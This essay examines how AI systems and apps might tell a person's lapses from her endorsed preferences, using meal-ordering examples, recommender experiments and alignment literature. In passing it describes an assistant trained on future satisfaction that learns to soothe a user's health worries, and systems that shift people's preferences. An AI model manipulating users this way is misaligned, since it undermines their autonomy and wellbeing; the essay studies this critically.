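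The app would learn more if Maria had also chosen the stew three steps before dinner and then switched to steak at the table. If the steak is worth 8, her first choice shows that the stew is worth more than 10, and her second shows that it is worth less than 16. Under the rational-chooser model, no fixed values fit both choices, so either one of them was an error or she changed her mind.

In practice, people also choose partly at random. If we combine the discounting with the Boltzmann formula and set β to 1, Maria would choose stew in advance and steak at dinner about 53% of the time, and Pavel about 31%. An app that started out treating Maria and Pavel as equally likely should be only 63% confident that the user was Maria after one such pair of choices. After ten such pairs, it could be over 99% confident.

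That is encouraging, but the example is very simple, and the app knows exactly how steeply Maria discounts. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally reveals too little about their values to work out which course of action would be best for them.

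Even when the inference works, the formula describes how strongly each meal attracts Maria, not which one she judges best. Ruth and Colin might both order stew in the morning and steak in the evening, although only Ruth would still think the stew was better when she ate the steak. So orders can be evidence that a meal was a response to temptation, but they don't show whether the person eating it still thought another meal was better.

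### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this kind of discounting into a program that infers what simulated diners prefer from the routes they walk. The diners' small grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives them some value on arrival and some a step later, so a diner who passes close to a doughnut shop can be strongly tempted by it even if the café is worth more overall.

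Alice takes the shortest path to the café, which leads past one of the doughnut shops, and she stops there for a doughnut. This is odd whatever she prefers. If she wanted a doughnut, the other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted to eat at the café, she should have kept walking. Her route makes sense if she is what economists call naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will give in.

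Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she correctly predicts what she will do later. She takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnuts.

Beth's detour suggests that she prefers the café but doesn't trust herself to walk past the doughnuts, because it makes her walk longer and is hard to explain otherwise. If she preferred doughnuts, she would have gone straight to them, and if she preferred the café and trusted herself, she would have taken the short route. The detour also means that she doesn't value the café far more than the doughnuts, because if she did, she could have walked past them safely. Maria's plan to take the stairs that come out by the salads is a detour of the same kind.

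Beth may still have made the detour for another reason. Her route also passes the noodle shop, so if the shop is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing that. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this difficulty is general, because a person's choices don't determine her values, patience and beliefs all at once. Researchers therefore have to restrict some of them in advance.

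In one example, Evans and colleagues' program is given three choices by the same diner. She eats doughnuts twice and takes the long route to the café once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as a random error. Their program, which allows for temptation, gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. So what someone chooses most often may not be what she values most, though 59% is not far above even odds. The probability rises if the program assumes that random errors are rarer.

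The researchers compared the program with human observers. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so there may not have been a real majority. In another experiment, 120 people first saw a diner go to the café twice. If she then ended up with a doughnut, they found it most plausible that she had given in to temptation, and if she took the detour, that she was avoiding it. People who hadn't seen the earlier trips more often thought, for instance, that she didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop or liked the other one better.

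It seems reasonable for people to want to know something about a person's history before attributing her behaviour to temptation. But these experiments test whether the program's inferences match those of observers, who can be wrong. Observers might assume that anyone eating a doughnut would rather have a salad. The diners were simulated, so nobody could ask them what they preferred.

People may also still be finding out what they like. If Maria has cooked lentils twice and burnt them both times, her orders reflect her cooking more than her values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. It proves that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

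### Eating more than one wants

Temptation can also affect how much people consume once they have started. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly emptied. In the paper's model, a forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to start and wants to stop after a certain amount, but an impulsive "system 1" may keep eating. Suppose each crisp the guest wants leaves her better off by 1, and each one she eats purely on impulse leaves her worse off by 1. If she wants seven crisps and eats seven, she gains 7. If she wants four and eats three more on impulse, she gains only 1, but the host sees seven crisps disappear either way. If the host then buys a more tempting brand and she eats four extra, she gains nothing, and if the crisps are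 more tempting still, she does better to avoid the bowl. This is how the model explains why some people use a platform more and more and then suddenly delete their accounts.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies how much foresight people need to train an algorithm to serve their interests. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation and system 1 decides for how long. Maria would face the same problem if she had to ignore the burgers on her screen today so that the app would show her fewer next month. If she finds it hard to think that far ahead at lunch, she may also find it hard to train the app.

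*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that we can't separate a person's preferences from her biases by looking at her choices alone, because any preferences can fit any behaviour when paired with the right biases. It also argues that favouring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, so designers have to add assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong.

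One option is to give the system a list of known biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the system may still get people's preferences wrong if the list omits an important one. A list containing only temptation would work poorly for meat eating, since OPTIMISE users rarely blamed cravings when their plans failed. Suppose Maria orders stew for herself on Monday and steak for her whole family on Saturday. An app that accounted for temptation but not for families might mistake Saturday's steak for a lapse.

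### Evidence that a meal was a lapse

Advance orders are probably the easiest evidence for a delivery app to collect. On randomly chosen days it could ask Maria at nine in the morning what she wants for lunch, and on the other days at one o'clock. If she chose meat 40% of the time when asked at nine and 80% of the time when asked at one, a settled preference for meat would be a poor explanation. Temptation would be a better one, but hunger could also explain the difference, because at nine she has just had breakfast. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes evidence that people's preferences shift both when a reward gets close and when they are hungry. Someone who orders a salad at nine may have underestimated how much food she would need.

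Self-binding, such as paying extra for a lunch card that excludes meat, is stronger evidence of what a person endorses. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Her first instruction shows what she endorsed when she gave it. The second could be a lapse or a change of mind, and she might use the same words in either case.

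The timing would also help. If Alice lifts the ban at seven in the evening with a burger menu open, and restores it the next morning, she probably gave in to temptation. If she lifts it on a Sunday after a large dinner and never restores it, she has probably changed her mind.

An app could also ask people the next day whether they regret a meal. Regret doesn't prove that a meal was a lapse, but if Maria regularly regrets burgers she eats alone at her desk and never regrets Sunday roasts, the app has some reason to treat them differently.

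The app might affect how much Maria regrets, though. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well would. She would then eat fast food without regret. An app that had spent months telling Maria not to worry about her cholesterol couldn't treat her lack of regret as independent evidence that she likes what she is eating.

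People make some food choices when nothing is tempting them. Maria might save a lentil recipe, search for vegetarian restaurants near her office, or leave meat out of her weekly grocery order. If Kleinberg and colleagues' model is roughly right, whether she opens the burger restaurant's page may reveal more about what she wants than how much she orders once she is looking at it. But people also shop for others and save recipes they never intend to cook.

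Of these sources, only direct questions could distinguish Ruth from Colin, because only they can be about the judgement itself. Soon after lunch, an app could ask, "When you ordered, did you think another dish would have been better for you, all things considered?" Ruth would say yes and Colin would say no. What sounds good might affect Maria's answers, as it can in any survey. Kanwal and Tran add that people often construct a preference when asked instead of recalling one they already had, so an app that asks every day may change what it is trying to measure.

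These sources can be wrong for different reasons, so they are more convincing when they agree. If Maria chooses lentils when she orders in the morning, buys them with her groceries and says she prefers them when asked, but chooses burgers only when she orders at one o'clock, temptation is a good explanation. If her answers are the only evidence that she prefers lentils, she may just be saying what her friend would approve of.

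This still assumes that people show what they value more reliably at some times than at others. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that revealed preferences mix people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and that every method for separating them relies on a judgement from outside. For example, economists who exclude choices made under addiction have to decide what counts as addiction. Trusting Maria more at nine than at one is the same sort of judgement. It is often sensible, but at nine she may have forgotten how much she enjoys a burger.

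### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a system designed to recommend what people say they would ideally want. They first showed 52 social media posts about news articles to 898 people, who rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article, how much they would "ideally" want to read it, and how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict the "actual" and "ideal" ratings from the answers about reading now and saving for later.

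In the main experiment, 6,488 new people said how likely they were to read or save 42 of the articles. From these answers, the models predicted which of ten other articles each person would actually want to read most and which they would ideally want to read most. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive the actual recommendation, the ideal recommendation or a random article. The two recommendations were the same for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom they differed. Participants could choose whether to read the article they received, but the researchers then had everyone read it so that people who would have skipped it could rate it too.

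| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart (out of 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
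| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Aiming at people's ideals therefore reduced clicks by about a quarter, which is a lot for a company that sells advertising. People also enjoyed the articles less, even though they felt better off for having read them. The recommender for ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the other was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

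A real platform could lose more clicks than this experiment suggests by recommending what people ideally want to read. When Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the people in the first study, the ideal recommendations scored about 15 points out of 100 higher than the actual ones on how much people ideally wanted to read them, but the actual recommendations scored only about 4 points higher on how much people actually wanted to read them. So the models weren't especially good at finding articles that people couldn't resist, and a platform with years of data on someone's clicks would probably do better. The experiment also gave each person only one recommendation, and nobody had to pay the amount they named.

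It is also unclear how these people understood "ideally". The researchers describe ideal preferences as preferences people desire to hold, which would make them second-order desires. But someone could say she would ideally read the finance tips because she thinks that is the best use of her time, because she wishes she found them interesting, or because sensible people read them. Helen, Omar and Grace might all say they would ideally have the lentils.

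The experiment shows that a system can learn to predict two kinds of wanting separately, and that people notice the difference when it acts on one of them. It doesn't show that a recommender can detect lapses. A delivery app could try the same approach by separately predicting which dishes people order now and which recipes they save for later.

### Feeds and chatbots since 2025

Newer studies of social media have found that what people choose for their feeds can be very different from what engagement predicts. In the 2025 study *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, people chose which values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the order of the resulting feeds had no correlation with the order that engagement had produced. The 2026 study *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* asked young adults to arrange their own news feeds, and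 found that these had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did. If engagement were a noisy measure of what these people wanted, we would expect their feeds to resemble the engagement-maximising feed more than random ones did.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that the clicks and views platforms collect disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. If the same is true of lunch orders, collecting more of them would make an app more certain about what Maria does when she is hungry and in a hurry, but not about what she thinks is best. Still, a gap between what people do and what they say is best doesn't show which one is the mistake. People who arrange a news feed for researchers, for example, may pick worthier stories than they really want to read.

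*Compass* (2026) tested a feed that people could correct with short written preferences while scrolling. They made 73 of their 92 corrections in the feed itself, whereas one person with more ordinary controls forgot that the controls existed. People using the new feed rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but the differences were small and could be due to chance. The result is mixed for a food app, because Maria may be most likely to answer a question while she is looking at the menu, which is also when the burger is most tempting.

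Language models raise the same problem, because developers train them partly on which replies people like. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* argues that what people want to hear during a conversation is often not what helps them later. The 2026 paper proposes that companies offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* gives the example of someone who is learning a subject but keeps asking for direct answers. Its 2026 survey of the field also notes that researchers lack real-world tests that follow people's preferences over long periods. This gap matters for detecting lapses because a request in one conversation, like a decision to eat one steak, has too many possible explanations.

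*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a small experiment on this. People saw ten prompts, each with one reply from an ordinary model and one from a version that the researchers had retrained. When asked simply which reply they preferred, people chose the retrained version 46% of the time. Other people were asked which reply they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves, and they chose the retrained version 53% of the time. So people's choices depend somewhat on which goal they have in mind. But the researchers supplied the goal, and we can't tell how many people would have had it otherwise. Pavel would probably choose lentils more often too if someone asked what he would order to lower his cholesterol.

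A language model has an advantage over a system that sees only a list of orders, because people explain themselves to it. Ruth might say "Get me the burger, I know I shouldn't", while "Get me the burger, I've earned it" sounds more like Colin. "I've read more about saturated fat and I'm not worried any more" might be a real change of mind or a rationalisation, and the assistant could ask when the user did that reading.

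*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios for testing how language models handle conflicts between a person's long-term goal and what she would prefer right now. By design, the long-term goal is always the person's genuine one, so the scenarios can test whether a model gives good advice once it is clear what the person really wants, but not whether it can find that out. If Maria decided in March that ten meat meals a week are fine, a model that treated her old goal as the genuine one would wrongly count every later burger as a lapse.

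## Should endorsed wants outrank choices when an AI infers values?

An assistant might correctly work out that Maria often orders burgers against her own judgement, and still have to decide whether to help her order the next one. Many people would say that it should go by her judgement. Applied to meat, the argument for this is:

1. Where the wants a person endorses conflict with her choices, the endorsed wants better show what she values.
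2. What people say about eating less meat is good evidence of what they endorse.
3. An AI system should be guided by what a person values rather than by what she chooses.

So an AI system should give a person's wish to eat less meat priority over the meals she chooses.

Here, Maria endorses eating less meat if she judges that it would be best, all things considered. The conclusion also covers what the system believes about Maria and what it does for her. These don't have to match, because the system could believe that she values eating less meat and still give her a burger recipe when she asks for one.

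### When the judgement is the mistake

Premise 1 treats people's judgement as a better guide to what they care about than the desires that defeat it. Nomy Arpaly disputes this in "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000). Her example is Emily, who has always judged that she should do a PhD in chemistry. Once she starts, she feels restless and sad. Her feelings come from good reasons to leave, such as the research not suiting her talents, but she ignores these reasons when she deliberates. She quits because of how she feels, while still judging that she should stay.

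Arpaly thinks Emily is right to quit, even though quitting is akratic. *Acting Rationally* (2019), a blog post about the article, draws the lesson that if we feel dissatisfied with our own conclusion, the cause may be a good reason we haven't considered. Arpaly doesn't claim that akrasia is faultless. In her later book, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she writes that following her best judgement can make someone significantly irrational, while acting akratically would make her "only trivially so".

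The best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck has grown up among slaveholders and believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is wrong, so he decides to turn him in. But when two men hunting for runaways want to search his raft, Huck keeps them away by leading them to think that his father is on board with smallpox. He believes he has done wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck protects Jim because he has come to see him as a person like himself, although he never thinks of this as a reason. His desire to protect Jim is therefore a better guide to what he should do than his belief that he should turn him in.

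Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel, especially its ending, doesn't support the lessons Arpaly draws from it. He may be right about Twain's Huck, but Arpaly's argument requires only that someone could be like the Huck she describes, and such a person is easy to imagine.

A similar case involving meat is easy to imagine. Daniel grew up on a sheep farm, where everyone thinks it is soft and wasteful to refuse to eat an animal you raised. He bottle-fed a lamb in spring and judges in autumn that he ought to eat it with his family, but he can't bring himself to do it and is ashamed. If premise 1 is right, his judgement shows what he values, and an assistant should help him get over his squeamishness. But his reluctance may be a response to the fact that he knew the lamb and that it could suffer, which his judgement leaves out.

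In Ruth's case, by contrast, there seems to be no reason to trust her desire over her judgement. She had already taken the taste of sausages into account when she judged that she shouldn't have one. She learns nothing new about them from the smell of the grill, which only makes her want one more.

Eating disorders are a much more serious problem for premise 1. Tessa tells everyone that she wants to eat less meat for her health, but she has an eating disorder, and giving up meat is a way to eat less that nobody questions. One evening she is so hungry that she eats a burger, even though she judges that it would be better to eat nothing. She is akratic on Davidson's definition, but eating the burger was the right thing to do. An assistant that prioritized what she endorsed would help her go hungry. Following her choices wouldn't protect her either, because on most evenings she chooses to eat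 too little.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. The case for the burger rests on Tessa's interests, because she needs to eat regardless of what she endorses or chooses. Shame can also distort a person's judgement without making her ill, for example if she wants to eat less because her partner mocks her appetite.

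A person may even have more than one better judgement. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) argues that someone can rationally hold two best judgements at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and can rationally act on the less comprehensive one. Maria might judge that a burger is best given the day she has had, and that lentils are best given everything she cares about. She would then endorse both lunches in some sense, and an assistant couldn't tell from premise 1 which to go by unless we added that the more comprehensive judgement counts for more.

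So premise 1 seems reasonable as a presumption but not as a rule. An assistant could look for exceptions by checking what a person's choices respond to. If Maria orders burgers only when she can smell the grill, her judgement is probably the better guide. But if she orders them only when she eats with colleagues, and has lentils when she eats alone at her desk, her orders may reflect that she likes company, which is a good reason she left out of her judgement.

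### Talk that costs nothing

Premise 2 concerns what people say. Anyone can tell a pollster that they want to eat less meat without giving anything up, which economists call "cheap talk". The answer may express a judgement, a vague wish or a friend's opinion.

People can also back up what they say by giving up comfort, time or money. The trials of pledges and plans provide some evidence of this, since participants put up with cravings and spent time on daily questionnaires. A person could go further by paying extra for a lunch card that excludes meat.

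Suppose that 40 of 100 people judge that they should eat less meat. When a pollster asks all 100 whether they want to eat less, 36 of those 40 say yes, but so do 30 of the other 60, so only 55% of the 66 who say yes hold the judgement. The canteen then offers those 66 the restricted card. Of the 36 who hold the judgement, 12 buy it, as does one of the 30 who don't. That means 92% of the 13 buyers hold the judgement, compared with 45% of the 53 who don't buy the card. In this example, buying the card is strong evidence that someone holds the judgement, while not buying it is only weak evidence that they don't.

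Asking an assistant for something falls between answering a poll and choosing a meal. If Maria asks for a week of dinners with little meat and doesn't mean it, she has to either eat them or plan the week again. The inconvenience is small, but it makes her request slightly better evidence of what she wants than her answer to a poll.

Costly evidence can support premise 2 but not premise 1. Tessa would probably pay a lot for a card that kept her from eating, because she sincerely judges that she should eat less. Her payment would show how firmly she holds that judgement, but not whether it is sound.

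And even a sincere wish to eat "less" meat is too vague to tell an assistant whether Maria's next burger conflicts with it.

### Looking for a better reasoner inside Maria

Under Premise 3, the system should look past what a person chooses to what she values. Behavioural economists have tried something similar with people whose choices are inconsistent. They treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned without error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification" and includes akrasia among the flaws that make people's preferences a poor guide to their welfare.

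Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists assume the inner agent has consistent preferences and the shell gets in the way, but they don't explain how the agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

In one experiment the paper uses as an example, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Even when the delivery time was the same, they were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks if they chose late in the afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of the choice doesn't seem to be a good reason for wanting a different snack next week, so the workers' choices look inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the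 mistake.

The workers might not have chosen the apple even if they had reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues explore this with an invented character called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. Otherwise he is just like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take cream cake if the cafeteria displays it prominently. They ask whether the cake's position would still affect SuperReasoner's choice. If he likes cake and fruit about equally, more intelligence won't help him choose between them, and the cake's position might still affect what he takes.

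They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two companies sell identical energy and a customer picks the more expensive tariff, she has presumably made a mistake, because she aims to pay less and the prices are objective. Choosing lunch is only partly like this. A doctor can tell Maria which dish is better for her cholesterol, but not how much her cholesterol should matter to her compared with taste.

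The objection is serious for an app that records Maria choosing lentils at nine and a burger at one, and infers that the real Maria wants lentils. It is weaker when the AI relies on a judgement the person actually holds. Ruth herself disagrees with her choice, so nobody has to invent a more rational Ruth who does. But a system that treats Colin's judgement before the barbecue as his real one assumes that he reasons better beforehand than at the barbecue, which is plausible but needs an argument.

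Economists and philosophers have also defended purification. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a response to Hausman's comments, the three critics acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they describe. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which roughly means reasoning well, from structural rationality, which means having attitudes that fit together. On the structural view, we can call someone's preference flawed because it doesn't fit her other attitudes, without the strange psychology of a perfect reasoner inside her. But Maria could make her attitudes fit together either by losing her desire for burgers or by deciding that burgers are fine, and consistency alone doesn't favour one over the other.

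### Whether helping her is paternalism

The other worry about premise 3 is paternalism, which is interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. Infante and colleagues compare nudges with a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent is openly paternalistic. She thinks her child would be better off with less chocolate, but she doesn't claim the child is mistaken about wanting it. Someone who nudges adults may be doing much the same thing, but she can seem to be only helping if she calls the choices they would otherwise have made "mistakes".

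If an app hid burgers from Maria, its designers could likewise say that they were making her better off as judged by herself, even if they had only guessed her judgement from her orders.

In reply, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and an app has to put something at the top of the screen. They are right, but this doesn't show that all influence is equally acceptable, because an app can put lentils first without making burgers hard to find.

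A better reply is that it isn't paternalistic to help people do what they have asked for help with. If Maria asks the app to list vegetarian dishes first, it follows her instructions by doing so, much as a friend would if she asked him to hide her cigarettes. The request matters because Maria made it. Inferring that she would have asked if she had thought about it is not the same, even if the inference is correct.

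The reply is weaker when someone has changed her request, as Carroll and colleagues' Alice did when she tried to lift her own ban on unhealthy food. An assistant that refuses follows her earlier request and overrules her current one. Whether this is paternalistic depends partly on what she agreed to. She consented to more if she said "Refuse, however much I argue" than if she said "Help me eat better". She should still have some way to change her mind, such as an instruction that takes effect the next morning. The delay would keep a craving from overriding her earlier request without binding her forever.

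Gabriel gives three objections to having AI systems simply follow people's choices, as designers might if paternalism were the only consideration. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, because they lack information, are addicted, discount the future too steeply or want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about what other people do, and some of these are malicious. And people adapt their preferences to what they can get, so someone who has had few opportunities may want little.

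All three apply to food. Maria's burgers may harm her heart. Her mother, who thinks vegetarians are pretentious, may want her to keep eating beef. And if her canteen had only ever served dry lentils, she might prefer burgers because she had never had a good alternative.

But the wants people endorse can have the same faults. Tessa endorses a diet that harms her. A man may judge it best that his wife eats less meat. A girl whose family gives the best meat to her brothers may sincerely say that she should have less of it. So Gabriel's objections are good reasons not to follow choices alone, but they don't support following endorsed wants instead. He argues for principles that let people direct the system but also set objective limits on harm.

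### Which reflection should count

An obvious way to deal with bad judgements is to count only those that people would hold under better conditions. Many philosophers and economists have proposed versions of this, in which serving someone's interests means respecting the preferences she would have with full information, careful reflection, no pressure and plenty of time.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that it is circular to give calm, careful judgements more weight, because wanting them to count for more is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. Omar, who likes to feel hungry when he smells the grill, might say that nobody should plan his meals based on what he thinks after a large breakfast.

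We could let each person decide which conditions count, but then we would need to know when to ask her. Suppose that on a quiet Sunday Maria says to trust the judgements she makes in quiet moments, but at one o'clock on Monday she says to trust the ones she makes when hungry. Which judgements an assistant follows will then depend on the day it asks, and either way it can claim to be respecting her meta-preferences.

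This is less of a problem if most people give the same answer in both states. Ruth trusts her quiet judgements even while she is eating the sausage. If Maria is like her, an assistant can ask at any time. It is a real problem for people like Colin, and the designers then have to choose for them.

Franklin and colleagues add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. If Maria loves burgers and only mildly wishes she didn't, it would be odd for an assistant to rule out burgers. So giving "priority" to what she endorses can't mean always following it. They also argue that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Maria might welcome a cooking course that taught her to love lentils but object to an app that had the same effect by secretly showing her unappetising photos of beef.

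It also matters whether a system serves a person's current preferences or the ones she will have later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define alignment when people's preferences can change, and find that all of them either lead the system to influence people in undesirable ways or make it much too cautious.

Two of these lead to opposite decisions in Maria's case. Suppose an assistant could talk her out of worrying about her cholesterol. In the first week, she rates the result as 10 points worse than if it had left her alone. After that she no longer worries, and rates each week as 10 points better. If the system adds up her ratings as she gives them, a year scores 51 × 10 − 10 = 500, so it will persuade her. If it rates all 52 weeks by her original values, the total is −520, so it won't. But a system that uses her original values will also hold her to them when she has good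 reason to change them, such as a reassuring blood test.

Kanwal and Tran propose that people should be able to endorse what has happened, judged by the preferences they end up with. They treat this as a limit on what a system may do, not as its goal. The limit alone wouldn't protect Maria, because she may be happy with the result once the assistant has soothed her. Kanwal and Tran recognise the danger of manipulation and want separate limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs.

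### A week of dinners and a burger recipe

On Sunday, Maria tells an assistant that she wants to eat less meat because of her cholesterol, and asks it to plan seven dinners. It plans two with meat, on Tuesday and Saturday. On Thursday evening, when the planned dinner is lentil soup, she asks for a beef burger recipe.

A system that puts choice first gives Maria the recipe and adds more burgers to next week's plan. The advantages of this approach are that it uses evidence the system already has, lets the system respond at once, and doesn't require anyone to decide which of her wants are respectable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. M. Hare similarly thought that the surest way to learn a person's moral principles was to study what that person did. But Maria's request on Sunday was also something she did, so a system that counts only what she eats ignores one of her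 choices.

A system that puts endorsement first goes by what she said on Sunday. A strict version offers her a bean burger recipe instead of the beef one. A milder version gives her the beef recipe but doesn't treat her request as evidence of what she values. The milder version is much easier to defend, because she may have changed her mind since Sunday, or the burger may be for someone else.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were". He intended it for a very powerful AI acting for humanity as a whole, and only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. An assistant that applied it to Maria alone would have to predict what a wiser Maria would want. She might want no meat at all, or she might think she had worried too much about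 cholesterol.

Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation itself to follow our wishes about how to extrapolate, which acknowledges the circularity that Franklin and colleagues describe but doesn't remove it. The present Maria also can't check a prediction about what her wiser self would want, so if the assistant told her that this self wanted soup, she could reasonably reply that she wanted a burger.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that it is far from clear how to put such an idea into practice, and that preferences are the wrong target anyway, because they come from people's values and reasons and change with the context. They suggest an AI should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It shouldn't be too certain about what someone values, and it should recognise that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. When a choice is hard, it should help her make an informed decision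 without pretending to know which option is best.

This fits Maria's case well. A good human assistant would probably hand over the recipe and perhaps ask whether to move the soup to Friday. But the standard doesn't specify how strongly a person's values must conflict with her request before those values take priority, and two good assistants might disagree about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide the details.

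AI developers already have to give their systems instructions about this. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's deeper goals and wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, and not to serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. It wants Claude to consider whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on it. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions, and generally to lean towards autonomy when a legal activity is dangerous only to the person who wants to do it.

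The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec cover a situation almost exactly like Maria's on Thursday evening. If a request seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and respectfully, then respect her decision once she understands the concern. Maria would almost certainly get her recipe under either company's guidelines.

| Approach | Thursday's recipe | Next week's plan |
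|---|---|---|
| Choice first | Gives it | More burgers |
| Endorsement first, strict | Offers a bean burger | Two dinners with meat |
| Endorsement first, mild | Gives it | Two dinners with meat |
| Extrapolated volition, applied to Maria alone | Depends on what a wiser Maria would want | Depends on the same prediction |
| Good assistant (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Probably gives it, and may mention the plan | Probably two dinners with meat, unless she says otherwise |
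| Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidelines | Almost certainly gives it, perhaps with a short reminder | Not settled, but her stated goal should count |

Edelman and colleagues criticize guidelines written as plain text, including the Model Spec, because the format doesn't define what a value is or how one value relates to another. As a result, they argue, developers have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations. They prefer systems that record why people care about something. In one of their examples, an assistant asks a user about health and finds that she means vitality and joy, not living as long as possible. If Maria meant that, an occasional burger with friends might fit her values well. Knowing her reasons would help, but a system would still have to get them from her, and she may not have worked them out.

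The approaches mostly disagree about next week's plan, which matters more than the recipe. Maria eats 728 lunches and dinners a year, and the burger is one of them. If the assistant took her request as a sign of what she really wants and raised her dinners with meat from two a week to five, she would eat 156 more meat dinners a year. So the assistant can give her the recipe without much risk, but it should be slow to conclude anything from the request.

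It could also ask her. After giving her the recipe, it might say, "Should I count this as one of your two dinners with meat this week, or change the plan?" Several answers would settle the matter:

- "It's for my brother" would show that the request says nothing about what she wants for herself.
- "I skipped the meat on Tuesday" would show that the burger fits her plan.
- "I know I shouldn't, but I want one" would suggest a lapse, and the plan should stay as it is.
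- "I've thought about it, and two isn't enough" would suggest a changed mind, and the assistant should change the plan.

Asking wouldn't settle everything. Colin would say he had thought about it. Tessa would say the plan had too much food in it, and an assistant that acted on her answer would harm her. The question may also influence the answer, because Maria might take it as a reproach. And if the assistant asked about every recipe, she would probably stop using it. Asking once, when the plan and the request clearly conflict, seems about right.

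### What the animals are owed

All of this is about how to serve Maria. A separate question is what an AI system should conclude from millions of people like her about how society values animals.

Wanting to eat less meat is easy to confuse with wanting farm animals to be treated better. Many people who want to eat less meat, like Maria, are thinking about their health, so a developer would be wrong to count them all and conclude that most people want better treatment for farm animals. It would be just as wrong to conclude that people who eat burgers don't care about animals, since many people who eat meat are uncomfortable about how farms produce it.

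Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar mistake. Suppose researchers ask people whether they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The researchers have learned what people would enjoy, but not whether people think companies should offer such a model once they consider the law and the writers. In the same way, what Maria wants for dinner is poor evidence of how she thinks farmers should treat cows, so researchers would have to ask her about that directly.

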